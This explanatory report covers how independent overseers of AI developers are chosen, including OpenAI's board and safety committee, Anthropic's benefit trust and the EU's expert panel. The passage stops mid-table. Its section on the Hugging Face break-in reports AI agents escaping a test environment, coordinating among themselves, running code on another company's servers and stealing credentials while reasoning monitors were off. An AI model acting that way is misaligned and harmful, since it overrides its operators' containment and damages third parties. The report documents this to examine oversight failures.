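# How independent overseers of AI developers and AI safety bodies are chosen and vetted

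## What overseers do and the steps by which they are chosen

Developers of advanced AI mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Overseers are people who have a formal role in checking these decisions but do not manage the organisation that makes them. Some sit on a company's board, while others advise governments, write technical standards or examine developers from outside. Much of the evidence they see is confidential, so the public has to judge them largely by who they are and how they were chosen.

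Two appointments in 2026 used very different methods. In September the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, itself chose Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI until 2021, as a new member of its safety committee (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). Three months earlier the European Commission, the EU's executive, had filled a 60-seat expert panel from people who answered a public call (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

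The appointing body is whoever has the legal power to put an overseer in office. The Commission appoints the EU panel and does not build the models the panel's experts examine. A board appoints OpenAI's safety committee, and most of that board's members also direct the company the committee oversees, as OpenAI explains in *Our structure*.

### The legal forms behind the seats

A company's board of directors hires and supervises its chief executive. Shareholders ordinarily elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained that it wanted a different structure because all these mechanisms push directors towards the shareholders' financial interests.

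A nonprofit board governs an organisation without shareholders. Its members cannot take a share of the earnings, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University notes in a commentary on OpenAI. If no outside group elects the members, they choose their own successors, which makes the board self-perpetuating.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. This structure legally protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't give the public a vote. Anthropic cited the lack of a public vote as its reason for adding a trust.

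A board committee is a small group of directors to whom the full board delegates a subject such as audit, pay or safety. A share class is a set of shares with its own rights, which lets a company separate voting rights from claims on profits. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company's Class N shares give the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Anthropic's Class T shares let a group of trustees elect a majority of its board but carry no claim on profits, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing.

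### What each kind of overseer can do

| Overseer | Usual appointing body | Main power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company director | Shareholders, a parent organisation or the sitting board | Hire and dismiss the chief executive; approve or refuse major decisions |
| Member of a board committee | The full board | Block, if the board has delegated that power; otherwise recommend |
| Trustee | The company's board at the start, then the sitting trustees | Elect and remove directors |
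| Member of an advisory council | The company or government that wants the advice | Advise |
| Member of a government expert panel | A government or the European Commission | Advise regulators and warn them of risks |
| Head of a regulator | Ministers, a president or a legislature | Investigate; give orders or impose fines where the law allows |
| Member of a standards committee | National standards bodies | Write requirements that auditors and regulators later apply |
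| Outside auditor | Usually the developer, by contract | Examine confidential evidence and report on it |

Few overseers of AI developers can block a developer's decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an exception. Under the California memorandum, it may require fixes, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, considers this encouraging but notes that nobody outside the company knows when or why the committee did so. Board committees with explicit responsibility for AI safety were rare until recently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compares developers' published safety policies, gave only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver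 scores above 25% for having one. By October 2026, Anthropic's board also had a safety and risk committee.

Electing directors is a slower form of oversight, because trustees who think a release is reckless cannot stop it and can only replace the directors who allowed it. Anthropic said at the outset that it did not expect its trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

Advisers and panel members depend on somebody else to act. The EU panel supports the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on the most general models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel to back a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. If an expert working on a task wants confidential information from a developer, a third of the panel must support the request, and the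 AI Office can still refuse it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes an auditor's job as verifying a developer's safety and security claims against non-public evidence, including staff interviews and governance records. Auditors put pressure on developers through their reports, but a developer that hires an auditor can influence whether the public reads the report.

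The harm a bad appointment can do depends on these powers. Two or three compliant members can keep a small committee from using its veto, whereas a 60-member panel can include several weak experts and still issue its warning.

### The seven steps of selection

Each step below gives somebody an opening to tilt the result.

1. **Defining the seat.** Someone decides what the overseer will do, what expertise the seat needs and how much power goes with it. The people who write this description can settle much of the outcome before any name comes up. Anthropic's trustees in October 2026 included a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a global health executive, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share filing, judged that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

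2. **Finding candidates.** Anthropic's board spent a year searching for and interviewing its first trustees. A private search like that tends to reach people whom the searchers, or their friends, already know. An open call reaches strangers, though only those who can spare the time will answer. The Commission pays its panel members for particular tasks that the AI Office requests and otherwise covers travel and some expenses, which favours experts whose employers will carry the rest.

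3. **Screening.** Officials or directors compare candidates with the criteria. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) demanded a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and no current job or contract with an AI provider. Whoever interprets the criteria has the advantage here. OpenAI has promised California that most of its company directors will be independent, and the company's board determines which of them are.

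4. **Appointment.** This is the formal act that fills the seat. A second body with a veto can shape the choice without using it, because the appointing body will avoid names it expects to lose. Anthropic has such an arrangement. When its trustees nominate one designated director out of their four, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and pass the decision to a vote of employees, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch.

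5. **Handling conflicts.** A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that could bias an overseer's judgement, whether or not it does. The Commission can refuse a candidate on this ground, or appoint the person but bar them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. When overseers step out of a decision because of a conflict, they recuse themselves. The process starts from what overseers report about themselves, so a forgetful or dishonest one can tilt it, and so can an official who badly needs the expertise.

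6. **Term and renewal.** EU panel members serve two years and the Commission may renew them. Anthropic's first trustees had one-year terms, with the trustees themselves voting on successors. Short terms give whoever controls renewal a hold over an overseer who wants to stay; long ones make a poor choice harder to correct.

7. **Removal.** The Commission may dismiss an expert who no longer meets the independence conditions, and it then picks the replacement, normally from a reserve list of qualified applicants. Overseers can also keep the seat and lose the power. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's nonprofit must warn the California Attorney General before any material change to its safety committee's authority, which at least makes a quiet demotion harder.

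The Commission controls nearly all seven steps for its own panel. A board of member states' representatives has a say in the number of seats, and the panel recommends its own chair. Commission staff do the rest, from writing the call to ruling on dismissals. This control does little harm when the experts want to warn about a developer, but it would matter more if they wanted to argue that the AI Office was enforcing the law too timidly.

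### Self-chosen overseers and a small pool of experts

Organisations often help choose their own overseers. When OpenAI's board created its first safety committee in May 2024, the directors leading it included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it would examine (OpenAI, 2024). Anthropic says its existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Its president, Daniela Amodei, also sits on the committee that nominates directors, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Nasdaq companies normally need independent directors for that committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder or group has over half the votes for directors.

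Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually give outside auditors access through private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of audits. The researchers want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

Developers have a fair claim to some say in who oversees them, because overseers may see trade secrets and security details that an attacker could use, and will learn little from staff who distrust them. These reasons support a right to object to a particular person on stated grounds. They are much weaker reasons for also letting the developer draw up the list of candidates, judge their independence and decide whether to reappoint them.

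Even if developers didn't choose their overseers, there would still be a shortage of independent experts. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, is expensive to build and largely secret, so many of those who understand it best have worked for its developers, taken their research money or invested in them. The researcher Christiano, for example, had led a team at OpenAI, served as one of Anthropic's first trustees and evaluated models for the US government before joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. Different bodies also draw on the same people, and seven of those who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* are on the European Commission's list of panel members.

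Leaving a developer does not always end a person's financial tie to it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation together held 47% of the company.

The Commission excludes from this pool only people who have a current job or contract with a developer, and requires the others to declare relevant work from the past five years. Former insiders therefore remain eligible, and officials decide case by case how much a past job matters. A ban on anyone who had ever worked for a developer would remove much of the pool.

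### Independence in fact and in appearance

An overseer is independent in fact if no outside interest influences their judgement. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about their ties would have no reason to doubt their impartiality. An overseer can have one kind of independence without the other. A researcher who owns shares in a developer might still vote to halt its next release, and one with no interests to declare might go easy on the same company in the hope of a job there.

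Selection rules have to rely mainly on appearances because nobody can inspect another person's motives. Applicants to the EU panel must disclose any interest that compromises their independence or "may reasonably be perceived to compromise" it. Under the Commission's guidance, a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict. Officials review each answer to decide whether there is one.

Financial ties are the easiest to handle because people can count them, publish them and sometimes remove them. They include more than shares. Not For Private Gain objected that two directors who joined OpenAI's boards in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Such a director may own no OpenAI stock and still have a business reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

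An overseer may feel loyal to a former employer or hope to impress a future one. A declaration of past jobs reveals only the first conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods, which are fixed gaps between working for a developer and auditing it, whichever comes first.

Social ties are even harder to vet. People who have shared an office, a doctoral supervisor or a cause for ten years may find it difficult to vote against each other, even if none of them has money at stake. The EU form has a section on spouses, parents and children, but a close friend on a developer's safety team would appear only if the applicant thought to mention them under "other relevant information".

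## OpenAI: a board that fills its own seats

The sitting directors of the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit, vote to fill vacant seats on its board and can remove a director by majority vote. They also put Christiano on OpenAI's safety committee. OpenAI's charter describes a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, which Lévesque (2026) quotes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, but the public has no vote on directors. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, as the Delaware Department of Justice explained in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

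A self-perpetuating board can hold to an unpopular mission because no investor can buy enough votes to replace it. But each set of directors picks the next, so the first directors' choices continue to shape the board. If the directors split over a vacancy, nobody outside the board can fill it for them.

### Seats for founders and donors

Altman and Elon Musk co-chaired the board when OpenAI started in December 2015. Musk was also one of its main donors, and OpenAI later said he gave just under $45 million. When he left the board in February 2018, OpenAI said this would avoid a conflict with Tesla, his car company, which was developing its own AI. In 2024 it published emails suggesting that he also left because the other founders had refused to give him majority ownership and control of a planned for-profit arm.

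In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the same year.

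By early 2023 the board had nine members. Three worked for OpenAI. Altman had been its chief executive since 2019, Greg Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The six outsiders were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the LinkedIn co-founder and early OpenAI donor Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis of Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman.

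### Three exits and a deadlock

Three of the outsiders left within about five months. Hoffman left in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments in companies that built on OpenAI's technology. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, a competing developer, in 2022. Zilis left the same month. OpenAI gave no public reason, but she has children with Musk, who was then setting up his own AI company, xAI. Hurd left in the summer to run for president.

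The remaining six couldn't agree on replacements. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that they had vetted four candidates for one of the seats and chosen none. Three of the six were employees and three were outsiders, so the next director might decide any dispute about Altman, which gave everyone a reason to hold out. Toner has said that Altman tried to push her off the board that autumn, after she co-wrote a paper that he considered too critical of OpenAI.

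On November 17, 2023, four of the six remaining directors, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, voted to dismiss Altman. On the earlier nine-member board, they would have needed a fifth vote from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. He had such a board in November 2023 because it had not managed to replace the three directors who left.

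### The board that came out of the negotiation

When the directors announced the dismissal, they said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave few details. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many of those employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

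Five days after the dismissal, the two sides settled. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and accepted an investigation into the events. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two people acceptable to both sides joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The old board formally elected the new one, but the employees and Microsoft effectively had a veto, since the board would have controlled little without them.

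The new directors oversaw the investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that the firm had found that the old board acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. On the same day the board gave Altman back his seat and added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. From then on, every new outside director joined a board on which the chief executive had a vote.

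Two of these recruits have since left the board. Simo became an OpenAI executive in 2025, and Summers resigned that November after Congress released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, only D'Angelo still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

### The safety committee, with Altman and without

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's research on controlling very advanced AI, left the same month. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", and Fortune (2024) wrote that his criticism could bring scrutiny to Altman's place on the committee.

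Taylor chaired the committee at first, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. Five OpenAI employees also belonged to it, including the heads of the teams whose work it would review. The committee had 90 days to examine the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a vote. He would therefore help write the advice about his own decisions and then help decide whether to take it.

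Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined the board and its Safety and Security Committee in June 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined both in August. OpenAI (2024) presented Kolter's appointment as a way to gain expertise in AI safety and alignment.

In September 2024 the board reconstituted the committee under Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members, and removed Altman, Taylor and the employees. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI has kept private the board resolution of September 15, 2024 that set out these powers. The committee was now independent of management in that no manager sat on it, but the board that chose its members still included the chief executive.

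### What the attorneys general demanded

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have taken most of this power away from the nonprofit. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit funded work in health care, education and science. OpenAI needed no objection from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general had won by October 2025, several of which concern who may sit on which board.

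The board of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the sole power to appoint directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. It can also remove them. Shareholders can remove up to one-third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power against directors who take the mission too seriously. That would be hard without the Foundation's consent, because the Foundation held 26% of the company at the closing. If every share carries one vote, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to back a removal.

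The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the company. The California Attorney General and OpenAI named Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring, but the Foundation could replace him with anyone else who is not on the company's board. The chair can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors regularly get. The chair therefore hears the commercial argument for a release, but owes no duty to the shareholders who would profit from it.

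When they decide on safety and security, the company's directors and the members of the SSC must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. But the Foundation holds a warrant, a right to buy more shares, that pays off only if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain argued that this financial interest could tempt the Foundation, and the SSC with it, to favour speed.

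The attorneys general were less successful in separating the two boards. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also became a director of the company. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep commercial and charitable aims together and "avoid fragmented governance". But the overlap greatly weakens the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors, because anyone on both boards who votes on whether to remove the company's board is voting on their own seat. The states' remedy for divided loyalties is annual training on directors' duties to each board, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

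The states also required OpenAI to reduce the overlap slightly, so that within a year of the restructuring at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. Neither state asked for a say in choosing the second. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded a week after the deal, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer treated this choice as a test of OpenAI's intentions. Whitmer, who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's statement, wanted more independent directors with expertise in AI safety.

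### The directors of 2026

The first two appointments of 2026 did not help meet that condition. On July 21 OpenAI added David Vélez, founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial services company BNY, to both boards. The OpenAI Foundation praised their experience of leading global institutions through technological change. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, which OpenAI was considering for as early as 2027. Critics have questioned whether the two count as independent, because their companies are OpenAI customers.

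Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on September 9, and attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the same day, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but stressed that these numbers were subjective. He wrote that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He said he was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they could verify. He kept a job in the US government, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters.

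This satisfied Delaware seven weeks before the deadline, because Delaware asked only for two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. It is less clear that it satisfied California, whose memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had likewise written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving there exclusively. Read literally, both phrases describe a director giving up a seat on the company's board, and nobody did. The *OpenAI Report Card*, compiled by critics in October 2026, nevertheless counted the requirement as met, though it described the result as the bare minimum and a suspected public relations move.

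Before the 2026 appointments, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, and now nine of eleven do.

| Foundation director | Joined | Background | Also on the company's board | On the SSC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Yes |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | November 2023 | Chief executive of the AI company Sierra | Yes | No |
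| Sam Altman | Returned March 2024 | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | No |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general, former head of US Cyber Command | Yes | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Machine learning professor | No, observer | Chair |
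| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Infrastructure investor | Yes | No |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Chief executive of Nubank | Yes | No |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chief executive of BNY | Yes | No |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI alignment researcher | No, observer | Yes |

D'Angelo is the only outside director who had a seat before Altman became chief executive. The other nine joined later, which makes them "co-opted" directors. Kolter and Christiano are the only AI safety specialists and the only two who owe no duty to the company's shareholders. They hold two of the committee's five seats, and the other three members sit on both boards.

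### What the committee has done

During the committee's first year and a half under Kolter, the public had no evidence that it had ever used its power. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter confirmed that the committee could request delays until the company had made particular fixes. He declined to say whether the committee had done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

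He testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Besides the two formal requests for a delay, he described many occasions on which the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. This is the best evidence so far that the committee does more than approve what managers bring to it, and it came out only because Musk, a former director, had sued. But it is one member's account, and outsiders can't tell from it whether the committee stopped something dangerous or asked for another week of tests that the company was happy to run.

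The limits of the committee's authority are equally unclear. It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor a definition of the phrase, which could cover training runs and internal tests or only releases. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain described this as a worrying gap between OpenAI's commitments and how its leaders think about the nonprofit.

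### The Hugging Face break-in

The scope of the committee's authority became a practical matter in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21, the day it announced the two bankers. About 1,200 AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and stole internal credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

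Not For Private Gain's September assessment, written before Christiano's appointment, focused on decisions OpenAI's staff made during the testing. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server; the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI's monitors, which read the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. The group concluded that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack, and that the committee might not be exercising the oversight the attorneys general had intended.

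The critics could not establish whether the company had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee had played any part in these decisions. Either possibility is bad for the design. If the committee knew about the escapes, it let the testing go on. If it didn't, its chair's right to information had not kept it informed of the events that mattered most, perhaps because no one had yet reported them to the company's directors either. The critics also doubted that part-time directors without dedicated staff could keep up.

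They also found a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The framework dated from April 2025, so it did not cover the committee's place in the nonprofit or its agreed power to stop a release. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework and slow some training in the meantime.

OpenAI's public response focused more on the incident than on the committee. It published a technical report on August 26, promised to isolate its test environments better and increase monitoring, and said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly by the time Christiano joined him, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage. TechCrunch had asked OpenAI what Kolter thought of the company's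 approach to safety after the incidents but received no answer.

OpenAI should give such answers in its first annual report on its mission, which the states also required. The report was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring was completed on October 28, 2025, and OpenAI had not published it by the time of the September assessment. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the report to explain when the committee had intervened, how the committee had learned of the incidents, how directors who sit on both boards handle their duties to each, and whether the Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors after a stock market listing.

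In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote to the SSC and two internal advisory groups the following week. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. This is one side of a dispute, but any committee of outsiders depends on people inside the company to tell it what to ask about.

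California's attorney general, who had negotiated the conditions, sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. It relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than the 2025 memorandum, so the court may never have to rule on whether the SSC did its job. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint contrasts this with the 27 incidents the company had disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

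OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). To show how serious the danger is, the state's lawyers quote a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and credit it to current and former OpenAI employees. The same sentence appears in the statement that Christiano published on the day he joined the Foundation's board.

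## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the company's seven directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, none of whom is a director of Anthropic, and they may not own any part of the company. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the people who control the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, also sit on the board of the company it supervises, and the foundation is a large shareholder in that company.

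Anthropic's sitting trustees choose new trustees, just as OpenAI's directors choose new directors. The trustees then elect most of Anthropic's board, which hires and supervises the chief executive. The trustees therefore have a say in who makes the company's decisions, but very little say in the decisions themselves.

### How the trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, as a committee that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, it had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had created Class T stock when it closed a large funding round that year. Only the trust holds this stock, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic also gave its newer investors a director of their own to represent their views.

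*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust's legal form. John Morley of Yale Law School wrote it with other lawyers who helped design the trust. The LTBT is a "purpose trust", whose trustees run it to achieve a stated aim. Its aim, which is also Anthropic's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Humanity can't sue, so the trust agreement gives the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

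Anthropic said in January 2026 that trustees serve one-year terms and consult the company when they elect their successors. Consulting could mean that managers comment on a list of candidates, or that they can reject one. The trust agreement presumably specifies which, but Anthropic had not published it by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong.

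Trustees can serve for years despite the short terms. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, has been a trustee since 2023. Annual votes give trustees a reason to stay on good terms with one another. If the company also has a say in renewals, trustees who want to stay have a reason to please it too.

### Who has served

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after its year-long search for thoughtful people of strong character who understood the risks and benefits of AI. Some already had ties to the founders, which a ban on owning shares does not affect. Christiano had worked with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, at OpenAI and had shared a house with him. Shah had been a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

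| Trustee | Position when appointed | Joined | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024, for a post at the US AI Safety Institute |
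| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026, for a post at Anthropic |
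| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist at Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving |

The fifth seat was empty in late October 2026.

Matheny and Christiano both gave up their seats when other work created a conflict of interest or might have created one. Their departures protected the trust's independence but left it with only three trustees for about 14 months, until Anthropic announced the first replacement, Fontaine, in June 2025.

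Cuéllar left the trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations. As a trustee, he had shared responsibility for electing the directors who supervise the company's managers. His move raises a harder problem, because any trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to elect directors its managers like. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did this. But when Anthropic announced the move, it did not say when the job talks began or mention any recusal or cooling-off period, so outsiders have little evidence either way.

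As an adviser on generative AI at Harvard, Stubbs helped its largest faculty secure access to several companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. He left that post less than three weeks before his appointment to the trust became public, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He is still on the faculty's committee on generative AI. This is arguably more of a problem for Harvard than for the trust, because the committee now has a member with a role at one of Harvard's suppliers.

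Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised Stubbs for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Willingness to disagree is a good quality in a trustee, but her praise is less reassuring than the same praise from someone else would be, because the trust oversees her company.

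### The directors it has elected

The trust's power over the board grew in stages that depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. Under the original plan, it would elect one director out of five, then two, then three. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The final stage came in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated check of claims about the company's certificate of incorporation.

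The trust did not elect a majority of the board until about 17 months after it gained the right to do so. It elected its first director, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, in May 2024. The Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed a year later. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft who had worked in Donald Trump's first White House, joined in February 2026. Anthropic did not name the trust as the body that elected Liddell when it announced his appointment, but loops worked it out by elimination. On April 14 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By then the board had seven seats, and his arrival gave the trust's directors their first majority.

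The trust-elected majority lasted 38 days. Kreps resigned on May 22, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and his seat was still empty on October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The shareholder-elected directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors. Under the certificate in force that autumn, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. Without such a conflict, the shareholder-elected directors would have won a vote that split along these lines.

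The vacancy coincided with Anthropic's preparations for its stock market listing. The company confidentially filed a draft registration statement in June, as Kahn noted, and amended its certificate in September. The first reports of a plan to give the founders extra votes, covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, also appeared that month. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling one seat.

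The trust's own vacancies may explain some of the earlier delay. For much of 2024 and 2025, three people, at least one of whom was also running a large organisation, had to find both new trustees and new directors. The vacancies don't explain why the trust recruited Bernanke in the summer of 2026 but did not replace Kreps.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17, days before the shares began trading. The company now has five classes of stock:

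| Class | Main holders | Share in profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public shareholders and co-founders | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
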